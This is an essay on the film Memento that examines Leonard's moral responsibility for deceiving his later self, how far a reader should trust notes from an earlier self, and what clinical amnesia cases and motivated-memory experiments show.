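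*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) explains that philosophers usually set two conditions for responsibility. The person must have enough control over the act and know enough about what he is doing. Leonard's control is doubtful in general. On one common view, a free agent is someone who would act differently if he had different reasons, but Leonard can't respond to a reason he no longer remembers. Kania imagines him innocently offering coffee to a person who told him fifteen minutes earlier that it would kill her. Within a single stretch of memory, though, he responds to reasons normally. In scene A he listens to Teddy, weighs what to do and takes several steps towards a goal, so it is hard to argue that he lacks control there.

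The man who fires the gun has a better excuse, because he thinks that Teddy raped and murdered his wife. Kania suggests that being tricked into such a belief might lessen a killer's guilt, or at least make the person who tricked him partly responsible, but in this case Leonard tricked himself.

Matheson discusses two ways of dealing with people who arrange their own excuses. He borrows from Matt King the example of Jill, who swallows a pill that will make her flail her arms uncontrollably and then walks into a china shop. She can't stop herself when the china breaks, but she is obviously to blame. *Tracing* theorists derive her responsibility for the damage from her earlier decision to take the pill, which she made freely and when she could foresee the damage. King prefers to treat taking the pill and breaking the china as one extended action. A commando who plants a bomb hasn't finished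 blowing up the bridge until the bomb goes off, and Jill likewise starts breaking the china when she takes the pill.

Leonard seems guilty under both explanations, because he chooses freely in scene A and both foresees and intends the result. King's version matches Sorensen's account of self-deception, so one could say that Leonard begins both deceiving himself and killing Teddy in scene A and finishes two days later.

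Unlike Jill, who loses control, Leonard keeps control but loses knowledge. Rudy's *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance* starts from the principle that ignorance usually excuses people unless they are to blame for being ignorant. *On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting* (2018), a chapter in a book on the philosophy of memory, argues that people sometimes control what they forget and can then deserve blame for it. Leonard can't help losing the memory, but he could have written down the truth.

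But Matheson thinks that tracing can go too far, and offers a case closer to Leonard's. Tracy, a vindictive neuroscientist of twenty-five, wants to kill George for getting a job she expected to have, but would rather wait until he has a family to lose. In case she softens by then, she builds a machine that in fifty years will give her an irresistible desire to kill him, and erases her memory of building it. She gradually becomes a kind person, marries George and is happy with him. When she is seventy-five, the machine switches on and she kills him.

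Tracing theorists and King would both call Tracy fully responsible for George's death. Matheson disagrees, because although Tracy at seventy-five is numerically the same person as Tracy at twenty-five, her attitudes and character are so different that he calls the two *practically distinct*. In his view, the younger Tracy is fully responsible, while the older Tracy is also a victim and has at least a partial excuse.

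Like Tracy, Leonard doesn't remember his plan, but Matheson excuses Tracy because she has reformed, and Leonard hasn't. Two days after scene A, he has the same temper, wish for revenge and willingness to kill a man without a trial. In that respect he is like Jill, who doesn't change between taking the pill and breaking the china. So by Matheson's reasoning, forgetting alone shouldn't give Leonard Tracy's excuse.

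A follower of Locke would object to the whole method. IAI's *Memory, Identity, and Responsibility* considers a murderer called Madison who remembers neither the murder nor anything that led up to it. On Locke's view she isn't responsible now, even derivatively, whether or not she is also a different person. The same rule would clear the Leonard of scene Ω of what he did in scene A, and about fifteen minutes after he shot Teddy, it would clear him of that too. This seems too lenient, though some readers may accept it for a man with brain damage. Leonard was counting on his own forgetfulness when he wrote the note, and the rule would let a person cancel his guilt by a method he chose in advance.

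Blame can still apply even if the writer and the reader are separate agents. In *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, Sebo (2015) supposes that each of us becomes a new agent every few seconds, and asks how much responsibility for the past would remain. He thinks nearly all of it would, because people already hold one another responsible in various ways for things somebody else did. He compares a person's successive agents to American presidential administrations, each of which has to build on what the last one left. An administration lasts four or eight years, whereas each of Leonard's agents lasts about fifteen minutes.

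Several of Sebo's categories fit Leonard:

- *Indirect responsibility*. Somebody who hands over a gun, expecting the other person to shoot, is to blame for doing so. Sebo says that the shooter normally deserves more blame, but the reader doesn't know that he has the wrong man and the writer does, so here most of the blame for choosing Teddy should go to the writer.
- *Complicity*. People who share an intention are each responsible for their part in what they do together, even if they act at different times and have different motives. The writer and the reader both intend to kill John G, but only the writer knows that Teddy has been put in his place. The reader is like a member of a team of assassins whose planner has lied to him about the target. He has joined in a killing, though not in the frame-up.
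- *Criticisability*. Sebo imagines identical twins who both drive home drunk, one of whom hits a child. The other twin didn't hit anybody, but his family can fairly criticise him for being someone who might have. The reader would very probably have written the same note in the writer's place, since he has the writer's character.
- *Liability*. A person who inherits money and then learns that it came from the drug trade may have a duty to give it up. Leonard wakes from each reset in a dead man's suit, with a dead man's car and $200,000 of drug money in the boot.

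Kania is right that it would be grossly unjust to punish Leonard's twin, if he had one, for killing Teddy, but Sebo's example of the twin shows that we can criticize someone without punishing them. Sebo also notes that punishing the guilty sometimes harms innocent people, such as their children. If Leonard were several agents, imprisoning the one who wrote the notes would also imprison the one who read them.

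So the choice of Teddy as the victim traces back to scene A, whether there is one Leonard or many. But tracing may make the man in scene V look more innocent than he is. He is ignorant only of the fact that Teddy didn't attack his wife. He knows that he is going to shoot an unarmed man who is begging him to look in the basement. Even if Teddy had been the attacker, this would have been a revenge killing, and Leonard would have been directly responsible for it, with no need to trace his responsibility back to scene A.

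He could also have discovered his mistake. Rudy criticises the tracing account for relying on too narrow an idea of control, and proposes one based on a person's capacities. If what matters is whether Leonard had the ability and a fair chance to find out the truth, he had both, because the basement was a few steps away. The writer's caption discouraged him from looking, so the failure is partly the writer's. Still, Leonard had told an unknown caller two days earlier that nobody should believe a person with his condition. He couldn't remember saying it, but he knew he had the condition.

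Matheson's account of Tracy's remaining responsibility also applies to Leonard. He distinguishes the attitudes people may fittingly take towards a wrongdoer, such as indignation, from the duties the wrongdoer owes, which include apologising, reforming, compensating and remembering. Indignation at Tracy is no longer fitting, because she no longer has the character it was aimed at. But she still owes an apology for what she set in motion at twenty-five, since becoming a better person isn't the same as apologising.

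Indignation at Leonard would still be fitting, since he hasn't changed, though it would bewilder him after the next reset. His duties are harder to meet. Hopkins points out that memories of particular events let feelings about them develop, so that a man can recall with shame something he was proud of at the time. Leonard can't do this with anything that has happened since his injury. If somebody told him about Jimmy's death, he could apologise to Natalie, but he would be apologising for something he had only heard about. His only way of remembering what he has done is to write it down, and he burned the record of Jimmy. He also takes a Polaroid of Teddy's body, but he thinks he has killed John G, so anything he wrote on it would be wrong.

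## When a reader should trust notes from an earlier self

About fifteen minutes after shooting Teddy, Leonard will have a Polaroid of a dead man and no memory of taking it. If he has written on it that the man was John G, he'll have to decide whether to believe the caption. He could treat it as a memory stored outside his head or as a statement from a witness, his earlier self.

### A diary as a witness

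Barnett argues in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?* that a diary entry is testimony and ordinary memory isn't. He imagines a detective who studies his clues, concludes that Professor Plum committed a murder, and tells the chief of police without going over the clues again. Whether the detective's belief is justified depends on whether the clues were good. The chief doesn't know the clues, so his belief depends on his reasons for trusting the detective. Years later, the detective has forgotten the case and reads in his old diary that Plum did it. Barnett thinks he is now in the chief's position, since all he has to go on is that somebody once wrote down a conclusion.

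The detective wrote the diary himself and is to blame for any mistakes in it, but Barnett argues that this doesn't make him less justified in believing it. In a case called Two Entries, a man once believed one thing for good reasons and another for bad ones, and he wrote both in his diary along with the reasons. He forgets all of it, finds the diary, and reads the two conclusions but not the reasons. He can't see any difference between the conclusions, so it would be irrational to accept one and reject the other. He is therefore equally justified in believing both, even though the bad reasoning was his own fault.

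Some of the earlier facts on Leonard's list about John G may come from careful work, but he can't tell from the numbering that Fact 6 is any different. If he is justified in relying on the others, he is about as justified in relying on Fact 6.

Barnett thinks someone who remembers a conclusion is better off than someone who reads it in an old diary. The person who remembers it normally goes on believing it for the original reasons, even when not thinking about them, while the diary reader forms a new belief for a new reason. Barnett doubts Clark and Chalmers's claim that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, but he says that if they are right, Otto's beliefs keep their original reasons, as memories do.

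If Leonard's tattoo works like a memory, his belief in Fact 6 is supported only by the reasons he had when he planted it, and he had none. If the tattoo is testimony, his reasons for trusting the writer may justify the belief. So his belief in Fact 6 is harder to defend under the theory that his tattoos are part of his mind.

In *Preserving Reasons*, Longworth (2021) defends a rival view of testimony, on which a speaker can pass on her reasons along with her statement, and a hearer who accepts the statement believes it for those same reasons. On this view, Leonard's well-founded notes would give him better support than his ill-founded ones, even if he couldn't tell them apart. But the view can't give him support for believing Fact 6, because the writer had no reasons to pass on.

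Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, agrees with Barnett that memory and testimony differ, and tests the idea on a puzzle by Frank Arntzenius. A coin toss decides whether a traveller, whom Weatherson calls Hugh, reaches Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. The guardians tell him beforehand that if he comes by sea, they will replace his memory of the journey with one of the mountains. Hugh comes by the mountains, and the guardians leave his memory unchanged. Many philosophers feel that he should now be only 50% confident that he came that way, since he would have the same memory in either case.

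Weatherson objects that this reasoning seems to limit Hugh's evidence to how things appear to him now. He argues that a fact someone learned in the past can remain part of their evidence. But if Hugh had forgotten the journey and had only a notebook, he couldn't use this defence. If he knew the guardians would have written "mountains" whichever way he came, he would learn nothing from the entry.

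### Competence, honesty and shared aims

To believe ordinary testimony, Barnett says, a person needs to be justified in thinking that the source is reliable and sincere. For notes to oneself, it helps to separate three things the reader needs from the writer:

- Competence: the writer had good evidence and interpreted it correctly.
- Honesty: he wrote only what he believed.
- Shared aims: he chose what to write, and what to leave out, to help the reader get what the reader wants.

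An estate agent can be competent and honest without sharing the buyer's aims. She may truthfully tell the buyer about the new roof but not mention that the cellar floods. "Don't believe his lies" is similarly true, but Leonard wrote it to make his later self ignore the one person who could stop him from killing the wrong man.

Handwriting doesn't guarantee any of the three. It does show Leonard that neither Teddy nor Natalie wrote the note, which is useful because both are trying to use him. But the earlier Leonard who wrote it had the same injury and the same fifteen minutes of memory as the Leonard reading it. He could lie as easily as anyone else, and in scene A he wanted the hunt to continue more than he wanted to find the right man.

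Most people are right to trust their own notes. They have little to gain from writing down a false time for a dentist's appointment, and they would probably remember doing it. Leonard does gain something from his lie, and his later self can't detect it because he forgets telling it.

### How much a note should change the reader's mind

Some invented numbers show how much even a modest doubt about the writer matters. Suppose the reader begins by thinking there is a 1% probability that Teddy is guilty. An honest writer who investigates Teddy will accuse him with probability 0.9 if he is guilty and 0.02 if he is innocent. The reader finds one note accusing Teddy. Bayes's rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the probability that Teddy is guilty and the writer accuses him by the total probability that the writer accuses him:

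```
(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02)
= 0.0090 / 0.0288
≈ 31%
```

In 10,000 cases like this one, Teddy would be guilty in 100 and innocent in 9,900. Careful, honest writers would accuse him in 90 of the guilty cases and 198 of the innocent ones, so most of their accusations would be wrong.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the writer had a motive for wanting Teddy dead, and that a writer with a motive accuses him with probability 0.5 whatever the truth:

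```
Accusation if guilty:    0.8 × 0.9  + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.820
Accusation if innocent:  0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.116

(0.01 × 0.820) / (0.01 × 0.820 + 0.99 × 0.116)
= 0.0082 / 0.1230
≈ 6.7%
```

The probability falls this far because the note is also evidence about the writer. Honest writers rarely accuse a man who is almost certainly innocent, but writers with a motive do so half the time. After reading the note, the reader should raise his estimate of the chance that the writer had a motive from 20% to about 81%.

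A second note seems to help a great deal. If the reader treats the two as honest and independent, he multiplies the probabilities for each:

```
(0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.02)
= 0.0081 / 0.0085
≈ 95%
```

But a writer with a motive doesn't investigate twice. Suppose he makes both notes or neither, with probability 0.5 of making both:

```
Both notes if guilty:    0.8 × 0.81   + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7480
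Both notes if innocent:  0.8 × 0.0004 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1003

(0.01 × 0.7480) / (0.01 × 0.7480 + 0.99 × 0.1003)
= 0.0075 / 0.1068
≈ 7.0%
```

So the second note, which seemed to make Teddy's guilt almost certain, adds only 0.3 percentage points. Smaller doubts about the writer also matter, as the same calculation shows for other chances of a motive:

| Chance that the writer had a motive | Teddy's guilt after one note | After two notes |
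|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31% | 95% |
| 1% | 27% | 60% |
| 5% | 17% | 24% |
| 20% | 6.7% | 7.0% |

If there is a 20% chance that the writer had a motive to mislead, additional notes accusing Teddy eventually make his guilt less likely. Assuming a writer with a motive always makes the whole set of notes or none of it, the probability that Teddy is guilty is 6.5% with three notes and 3.7% with ten. An honest writer who investigated afresh each time would probably fail to accuse Teddy at least once in ten attempts, even if Teddy were guilty, so ten accusations in a row suggest a motive.

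Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse this effect with examples from archaeology, legal evidence and cryptography. They find that agreement among many pieces of evidence can lower confidence in a conclusion if the whole process may have failed, and that even a low rate of such failures makes high confidence very hard to reach. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) repeats an example about a police line-up. If enough witnesses unanimously pick out the same suspect, it may be more likely that something contaminated the process than that they all remembered correctly.

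The invented numbers make Leonard's position look rather bad because they assume that half of all writers with a motive would pick Teddy. If a writer wanted somebody to hunt and picked Teddy only one time in twenty, one note would still give a probability of 22%. But Leonard wrote his two notes against Teddy on the same afternoon for the same purpose, so he should count them as little more than one. The vehicle registration doesn't settle the matter either, since he chose that plate because it was Teddy's.

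### What a reader can infer from missing records

Leonard also burns two photographs in scene A, so his later self has to decide what to conclude when he finds no such photographs. The economists Bénabou and Tirole model a similar problem mathematically in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002). They wanted to explain how a rational person could hide bad news about his own abilities from himself.

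In their model, a person expects his later self to give up on things too easily, so he wants that later self to be confident. He either receives bad news about his ability or receives no news. If it is bad, he can make himself less likely to remember it, for instance by avoiding reminders or destroying records, though this may cost him something. When his later self recalls no bad news, he can't tell whether there was none or whether he got rid of it. But he knows that he had a reason to get rid of it, so he isn't completely reassured. How confident he should be that there was no bad news is given by

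```
r = q / (q + (1 − q) × (1 − λ))
```

Here *q* is the probability that there was never any bad news, *λ* is the probability that bad news would have survived, and *r* is the probability that there was never any, given that he can't find any.

To apply this to Leonard with more invented numbers, let "bad news" mean evidence that his hunt is over or that he is after the wrong man. Suppose there is a 60% chance that he has never come across any, and that when he does, he keeps it only one time in four:

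```
r = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 67%
```

So after finding nothing, he should be 67% confident that there was nothing to find, only slightly more than the 60% he started with. He could be certain if he always kept such evidence, but he would stay at 60% if he always destroyed it, because he would then find nothing whether or not it had existed.

Bénabou and Tirole also model people who only partly understand their own habits. They multiply the second term of the denominator by a number *π* between 0 and 1. At 1, the person fully accounts for his habit of suppressing bad news, and at 0 he doesn't account for it at all. With the same figures, a half-aware Leonard (*π* = 0.5) would be 80% confident that there was no bad news, and a naive one (*π* = 0) would be 100% confident.

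Someone who suppresses bad news can't take comfort later in finding none, even when there was none to suppress. Bénabou and Tirole compare him to a ruler whose courtiers are afraid to bring him bad news. They also find that two similar people, or one person at different times, can settle into opposite habits. If someone regularly suppresses bad news, his later self gives little weight to its absence, so he is less likely to become overconfident and has less reason to stop suppressing it. If he is usually honest, his later self trusts that absence, so hiding anything is more likely to make him overconfident.

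In the model, people can lose memories but can't invent them, so it fits the burned photographs but not Fact 6. Leonard's later self therefore has to discount the evidence he finds as well as the absence of evidence.

Bénabou and Tirole think a person who keeps destroying bad news will probably notice the habit or hear about it from somebody else. Leonard can't notice it, because he forgets each occasion. He remembers being an insurance investigator whose job was to catch other people lying. He also thinks he has only ever wanted to find his wife's killer, so he can't see why he would have hidden evidence from himself. In the model's terms, his *π* is close to zero.

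Leonard can see one gap in his evidence, the missing pages in the police file. But he keeps no record of Teddy's claim that Leonard removed them himself, and somebody else could have taken them. Bénabou and Tirole describe a similar ambiguity in a footnote. A person may remember drinking a lot of wine one evening but be unable to tell whether he wanted the wine or wanted to forget something.

### Whether Leonard can afford to doubt his notes

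Leonard might reply that this kind of checking is practical only for people who can form new memories. If he doubts Fact 6, he has to check it against another record, which he probably made himself and would have to check too. He would also forget the result of any check unless he wrote it down, and then he would have to doubt that note as well. He would never finish checking, so he could never act.

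This is partly right, because nobody can check everything before relying on anything. Barnett's account allows that people may be entitled to trust a source by default, without evidence that it is reliable. But philosophers who accept default trust generally think it no longer holds when there is good reason for doubt. Leonard has such a reason, because he knows about his condition and knows that he rarely records his sources. He has to start by trusting something, but that doesn't mean he should trust every note equally.

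Leonard can also check some things without using his notes. In scene V, Jimmy's body is in the basement and there are bullets on the seat of the pickup outside. Leonard could look at both and think about them within the same fifteen minutes, without writing anything down. The endless series of checks is a problem only when he needs the result after his memory resets.

How much doubt Leonard can accept also depends on what he is about to do. Obeying the tattoo that reads "eat" when he has already had lunch does very little harm, but he can't undo shooting the wrong man. Even a reader who assumed both notes in the example were honest and independent would be wrong about Teddy's guilt almost one time in twenty. Leonard also had time to put off the killing for a day, though he would have needed to leave himself a note explaining why.

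### Whether ordinary memory is any safer

Hopkins argues that people can repeat a story until they take it for a memory. If he is right, people with normal memories may share Leonard's difficulty, even though they seem able to remember how they learned something. Their vivid memories may also be edited records, with no burned photograph or altered page for them to find.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* gives a more general reason for concern. On the prevailing view, people routinely reconstruct their memories. That would be alarming if memory were supposed to work like an archive, but a reconstructed memory can still be accurate. The Villanova University handout adds that confidence is only weakly related to accuracy, and mentions that Leonard is quite sure he has never killed anyone before. It also quotes Nolan as saying that making the film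 left him much less confident in his own memory. Nolan described Leonard's system as an extension of his own habits, such as writing phone numbers on his hand.

This doesn't refute Barnett. He deliberately considers only easy cases, in which someone has kept both a belief and its evidence for a short time and has no reason to doubt their memory. He accepts that forgotten evidence and failures of memory raise harder questions. Hopkins writes about memories that someone has had years to rework and strong reasons to change.

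Notes and memories can also correct each other. A note made at the time doesn't change as the memory does, and someone who remembers writing a note knows whether he meant it. Leonard can't use his memory to check anything he has written since his injury.

### Which safeguards would work

Bénabou and Tirole quote Charles Darwin's rule of immediately writing down any fact that went against his general results, because he had noticed that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones. If Leonard had followed this rule, he would have written down Teddy's account in scene A, perhaps with "Teddy says" in front of it. The rule works well against forgetting, but the writer has to follow it just when he least wants to. Leonard could have written the account down, but he wrote something else.

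Dates and sources on the notes would have helped with most of Leonard's honest mistakes, but a writer determined to mislead can leave them out or make them up. They make lying harder only if the reader refuses to act on any note that lacks them.

Numbered pages would help a reader detect destroyed notes, since if he found pages 11 and 13, he would know that page 12 was missing. But he wouldn't know what was on it, and a patient writer could hide the gap by recopying the whole notebook without that page.

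If Leonard had kept a second copy of every photograph where he couldn't destroy it, such as in a bank vault, the copies would have survived when he burned the originals. But he could still have added Fact 6. Durable records preserve lies as well as truths, and his tattoos are already the hardest of his records to destroy. A vault would help most if everything went into it automatically, so that Leonard couldn't choose what to keep.

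An outside witness is probably the best safeguard, because the writer can't control what another person remembers. Bénabou and Tirole ask whether someone might prefer friends, a partner or surroundings that always confront him with the truth about himself, however unpleasant. Leonard has Teddy, who knows more about his recent past than anyone else in the film but also wants the $200,000 in the boot of Leonard's car. He would do better with someone who had nothing to gain, such as a doctor or a lawyer, and who kept their own notes of what he told them. Even then, the writer could discredit this witness as Leonard discredited Teddy, by writing "Don't believe his lies" on the back of a photograph.

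An earlier Leonard who still wanted the truth would have to make all these arrangements, and they would have to be hard for a later Leonard to undo. His skin might be a good place for them. A tattoo telling him to ring a particular lawyer before he hurts anyone would need no evidence about John G, and he couldn't burn it in a moment of anger. He could still cover it up, as a bandage hid "Never answer the phone".

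## Evidence from people with amnesia and from experiments on memory

Psychologists have followed a few people with amnesia who, like Leonard, depend on what they write down. One built a system of notes that worked, and another kept a diary in which he crossed out his own entries. How far their cases apply to Leonard depends on how realistic his condition is. Specialists think it is more realistic than most amnesia in films, but most films portray amnesia poorly.

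### How Leonard's condition compares with real amnesia

*Memories aren't made of this* (Baxendale, 2004), a review in the *British Medical Journal*, concluded that most amnesia in films bears little relation to reality. According to *Thanks for the Memories* (Svitil, 2005), Baxendale had found amnesic characters in 60 films, the earliest a silent film from 1915. In a typical plot, a blow to the head erases the hero's past but leaves him fully able to learn new things, and a second blow may cure him. After a real head injury, people often have trouble learning and retaining new information.

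Mind Hacks' *Memory loss at the movies* (2009) reports that Baxendale judged three films accurate: *Memento*, the Spanish-language film *Sé quién eres*, and the cartoon *Finding Nemo*, in which a blue fish can't hold on to names or remember where she is going. KevinMD (2004) quotes Baxendale's observation that Leonard keeps his identity, has lost few memories from before his injury, and has several of the severe everyday difficulties that people with amnesia face.

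Leonard remembers his own name, which may correct a common misconception about amnesia. In a 2011 survey of the American public, *What People Believe about How Memory Works*, 82.7% of respondents agreed that people with amnesia typically can't recall their own name or identity. All 16 memory experts who answered the same question disagreed. The survey report names *Memento* as one of the few films that come close to portraying amnesia accurately.

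Leonard's condition is fairly realistic, but its cause is less convincing. Svitil writes that profound amnesia usually follows brain surgery, an infection or a stroke. *How the Brain Retrieves Forgotten Memories* (2004) also contrasts the film's blow to the head with the usual causes, stroke and other illness.

His resets may also be too complete. In Dodd's bathroom he loses everything at once, which fits the textbook view that amnesia destroys long-term storage and spares a separate short-term store. Some psychologists doubt that there are two stores. *Long-Term Recency in Anterograde Amnesia* explains that their theories predict people with amnesia should still recall the latest events better than earlier ones, even over longer periods. If they are right, a real person with Leonard's condition might still remember something of the last thing he did before a reset.

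One reported patient resembles Leonard more closely than the usual stroke cases do. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* retells the case of a young woman whom Markowitsch and co-workers described in 1999. For more than 15 years after a whiplash injury, she could keep new information for only one to four hours. Her memories from before the injury stayed precise and vivid. Her doctors classed the amnesia as *functional*, a term for symptoms that doctors can't attribute to physical damage.

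A functional amnesia can disable someone for many years, as it did the woman with whiplash. Patients don't necessarily have more control over a mental condition than a physical one, though an insurance policy may treat the two differently. Yet Sammy Jankis's wife suspected him of faking once Leonard had called his condition mental.

Nolan came this close to clinical reality without much medical research. According to The Science and Entertainment Lab's *Cinematic Visions of Brain Injury, Amnesia, and the Art of Remembering*, he deliberately limited his reading of medical cases because he wanted Leonard to be an everyman and not a "medical freak". He meant Leonard's problems and solutions as exaggerated versions of other people's.

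### Conditioning, and the test that Sammy failed

Leonard's claim that he can learn through conditioning is broadly right. In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described hiding a pin in his hand and pricking a woman with amnesia when he greeted her. She later refused to shake hands with him, though she didn't remember the pinprick. Half a century later, the psychologist Brenda Milner asked Henry Molaison, who had lost the ability to form lasting memories after brain surgery, to trace a star that he could see only in a mirror. He improved over three days but didn't remember doing the task before.

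Leonard's habit of reaching for his photographs is therefore plausible. Claparède's patient also had the kind of feeling Leonard complains about, since she was wary of a man but couldn't recall what he had done. Her wariness was justified, but she couldn't check that.

Leonard relies on the same research when he investigates Sammy. The doctors ask Sammy to pick up objects, and the same ones always give him an electric shock. Sammy never learns to avoid them. Leonard reasons that a man with physical brain damage would have learned, so Sammy's problem must be mental.

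The first half of this is a reasonable generalisation, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because brain damage can also affect conditioning. In a 1995 study, Antoine Bechara and colleagues repeatedly exposed three patients to a signal followed by a loud horn. One had damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for new memories of facts and events. His body learned to react to the signal, but he couldn't say which signal came before the horn. Another had damage to the amygdala, which is important for learning fear. She could name the signal but had no bodily reaction. The third had damage to both and learned neither. If Sammy's injury were like the third patient's, he would fail the test for purely physical reasons.

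Someone faking amnesia might also fail the test by repeatedly picking up the wrong object, if they didn't know that real patients can learn from shocks. Teddy says that Sammy was faking. Sammy's result is therefore consistent with functional amnesia, widespread brain injury or fraud, and Leonard had no grounds for choosing the first.

### J.C.'s system and Clive Wearing's diary

J.C. was 20 when a weakened artery burst in his brain. When he came for rehabilitation, he couldn't remember anything from one minute to the next. Over about ten years he developed a sophisticated system of diaries and other external memory aids, which he learned to use to compensate for many of his problems. *Coping with amnesia* (Wilson, J.C. and Hughes, 1997) describes how the system grew. J.C. and his co-authors compiled the report from notes that he, his aunt and his clinical psychologist had kept over the ten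 years.

J.C.'s success is good evidence that a person with severe amnesia can manage much of daily life with notes, as Leonard says he can. But J.C. took a decade to develop his system and was still refining it afterwards. To improve such a system, somebody has to notice a failure and remember it long enough to change something. J.C. had two other people who could do that. When Leonard finds the tattoo "Never answer the phone" under a bandage too late, he soon forgets that he was late, so he has no reason to put the next warning somewhere better.

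J.C.'s aunt and psychologist were also outside witnesses of the kind Leonard lacks. If J.C. had written down something untrue about his week, they might have given a different account, and they had no obvious reason to mislead him. Their notes weren't a check against fraud, though, and nothing suggests that J.C. needed one.

*The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* also describes a patient from the 1930s who managed partly without notes. He once worked out that it must be Sunday because he was wearing a suit, and another time that he wouldn't be travelling by train because he wasn't dressed for it. These inferences are sensible as long as somebody has dressed him for the right occasion. Leonard makes a similar inference from the coaster in his suit pocket, but it fails because the suit was Jimmy's.

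Clive Wearing treated his own records very differently. He was a musician and scholar at the height of his career when he caught herpes simplex encephalitis, a brain infection, in 1985. In *Prisoner of Consciousness*, Wilson and Wearing (1995) call his amnesia extremely severe compared with other reported cases, particularly in how much of his earlier life he forgot. He constantly felt that he had just woken up.

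He recorded these awakenings in a diary, first on scraps of paper and then in a notebook. In a video published by Macmillan, his wife Deborah says he felt an inner compulsion to write down the momentous event of waking. At 10.50 he would write that he was awake for the first time, then see that he had written the same thing at 10.48, and say no. He crossed out the earlier entries and wrote new ones, which he later rejected too.

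The entries from 10.48 and 10.50 can't both be right, since he can't have woken for the first time twice. Wearing kept the one that matched how he felt at that moment. He was right to reject the older claim, but the feeling was no better as evidence at 10.50 than it had been at 10.48, so he should have doubted the new claim too.

Wearing's diary shows that a person with amnesia doesn't have to accept whatever his earlier self wrote. Clark counts a record as a belief only if the person endorses it automatically, and Wearing's entries fail that condition once he has reason to look back at them. But he and Leonard may be less different than they seem. Wearing's old entries contradicted a powerful experience he was having as he read them, while Fact 6 contradicts nothing Leonard remembers and gives him something he wants. If Leonard found a note in his own hand saying that Catherine had survived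 the attack, he might well cross it out.

A strong belief can also survive contrary evidence when no one has crossed anything out. Kubie describes visiting his grandfather, who had dementia and believed that his New York bedroom was a hotel in Japan. When Kubie and his grandmother told him that all the furniture was his own, he replied that the hotel was so splendid that it had copied his bedroom. He accepted the evidence but explained it in a way that fit his belief. Psychologists call this *confabulation*, filling a gap with an invented explanation that one sincerely believes.

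No published case seems to describe a patient with amnesia who deliberately left himself a misleading note. This is only weak evidence that it never happens, because a doctor would learn of such a note only if the patient admitted to it before forgetting, or if somebody else knew it was false. Patients in rehabilitation also mostly write notes about appointments and daily tasks, and few of them probably have as strong a motive to lie as Leonard has in scene A.

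### How people with normal memories lose bad news

People with normal memories can't count on forgetting a lie in fifteen minutes, but they do forget unwelcome information over weeks and months. Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, tested how this happens with news about people's own intelligence, which most people care about.

He gave volunteers at the University of Bonn, most of them students, ten puzzles from a standard non-verbal intelligence test. He grouped each volunteer with nine people who had taken the test earlier, and asked how likely the volunteer thought they were to rank in the top half of the ten. Volunteers then learned whether they had done better or worse than each of three randomly chosen members of their group. Beating at least two of the three counted as good news. Because the choice was random, two people with the same rank could receive different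 news, so he could separate the effect of the news from any tendency of cleverer people to remember better.

Some volunteers gave a new estimate on the same day, and others came back a month later. The effect sizes come from a discussion-paper version of the study, Zimmermann (2019). They show the average change in the volunteers' estimates, in percentage points:

| News received | Same day (178 people) | A month later (109 people) |
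|---|---|---|
| Good | Up 10.8 | Up 11.1 |
| Bad | Down 14.2 | Down 3.8 |

People took bad news seriously when they heard it, but most of its effect was gone a month later, while good news kept its full effect. Another 52 people received no news, and their average estimate hardly changed over the month.

In a further experiment, Zimmermann asked 119 people after a month how many of their three comparisons had been favourable, and offered two euros for the right answer. About 91% of those with good news answered correctly, compared with 50% of those with bad news. A quarter of the bad-news group said they couldn't recall, though that answer earned nothing. Those who misremembered bad news tended to remember it as better than it was. They had taken in the news at the time, since all but one of the 119 could repeat it correctly about 20 minutes after hearing it.

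The effect was weaker when people had more reason to be accurate. When Zimmermann told them in advance that they would have to estimate their rank again, bad news had a more lasting effect on their beliefs. When he unexpectedly offered much more money for correct recall, people remembered bad news better, so at least some of them must still have had the information and needed a reason to look for it. Leonard doesn't retain the information, so no reward could make him recall what he did in scene A.

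Chew, Huang and Zhao (2020) tested whether people remember things that never happened. Amelio and Zimmermann (2023) describe the design in their review, *Motivated Memory in Economics*. Several months after people had taken an intelligence test, the researchers showed them six questions with the correct answers, four from the test and two that hadn't been in it. For each question, people could say that they had answered it correctly, had answered it incorrectly, hadn't seen it, or didn't remember.

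This let the researchers count three flattering mistakes:

- Amnesia: forgetting a wrong answer.
- Delusion: remembering a correct answer to a question that wasn't in the test.
- Confabulation: remembering a wrong answer as a correct one.

All three were more common than the corresponding unflattering mistakes, and Amelio and Zimmermann put their frequency between 25% and 50%. The first resembles the burning of the photographs, because bad news disappears, while the second is closer to Fact 6, because something appears where there was nothing. Chew and colleagues also extended Bénabou and Tirole's model so that a person can pass on good news to a later self without having received any.

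In that model, confidence is especially useful to people who put too much weight on the present. The experiment only partly supports this. These people had more false memories, but they were no more likely to forget their wrong answers.

Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied 239 managers at a chain of food and drink shops, each in charge of one shop. Every quarter the firm ranked its managers against one another, sent each of them the complete ranking and paid bonuses that depended on it. The median bonus was about 22% of base salary, so the managers had good reason to pay attention to the ranking.

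The researchers asked managers to recall where they had placed in a ranking they received about two months earlier, and paid $1.50 for an answer within ten places. The best performers remembered accurately, but managers below the very top made substantial errors, mostly in their own favour. This fits the idea that people prefer flattering memories, though someone at the top can't overstate their rank.

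The managers also predicted which quintile (fifth) of the next ranking they would be in, for a prize of about $22. Among the 212 whose predictions the researchers could check against the result, 47% aimed too high and 17% too low. A prediction that turned out too high may still have been reasonable, so for 77 managers with longer records, Huffman and colleagues also compared the predictions with those of a statistical model based on each manager's past results. By that standard, 48% were overconfident and 21% underconfident, and the average prediction was about half a quintile too high.

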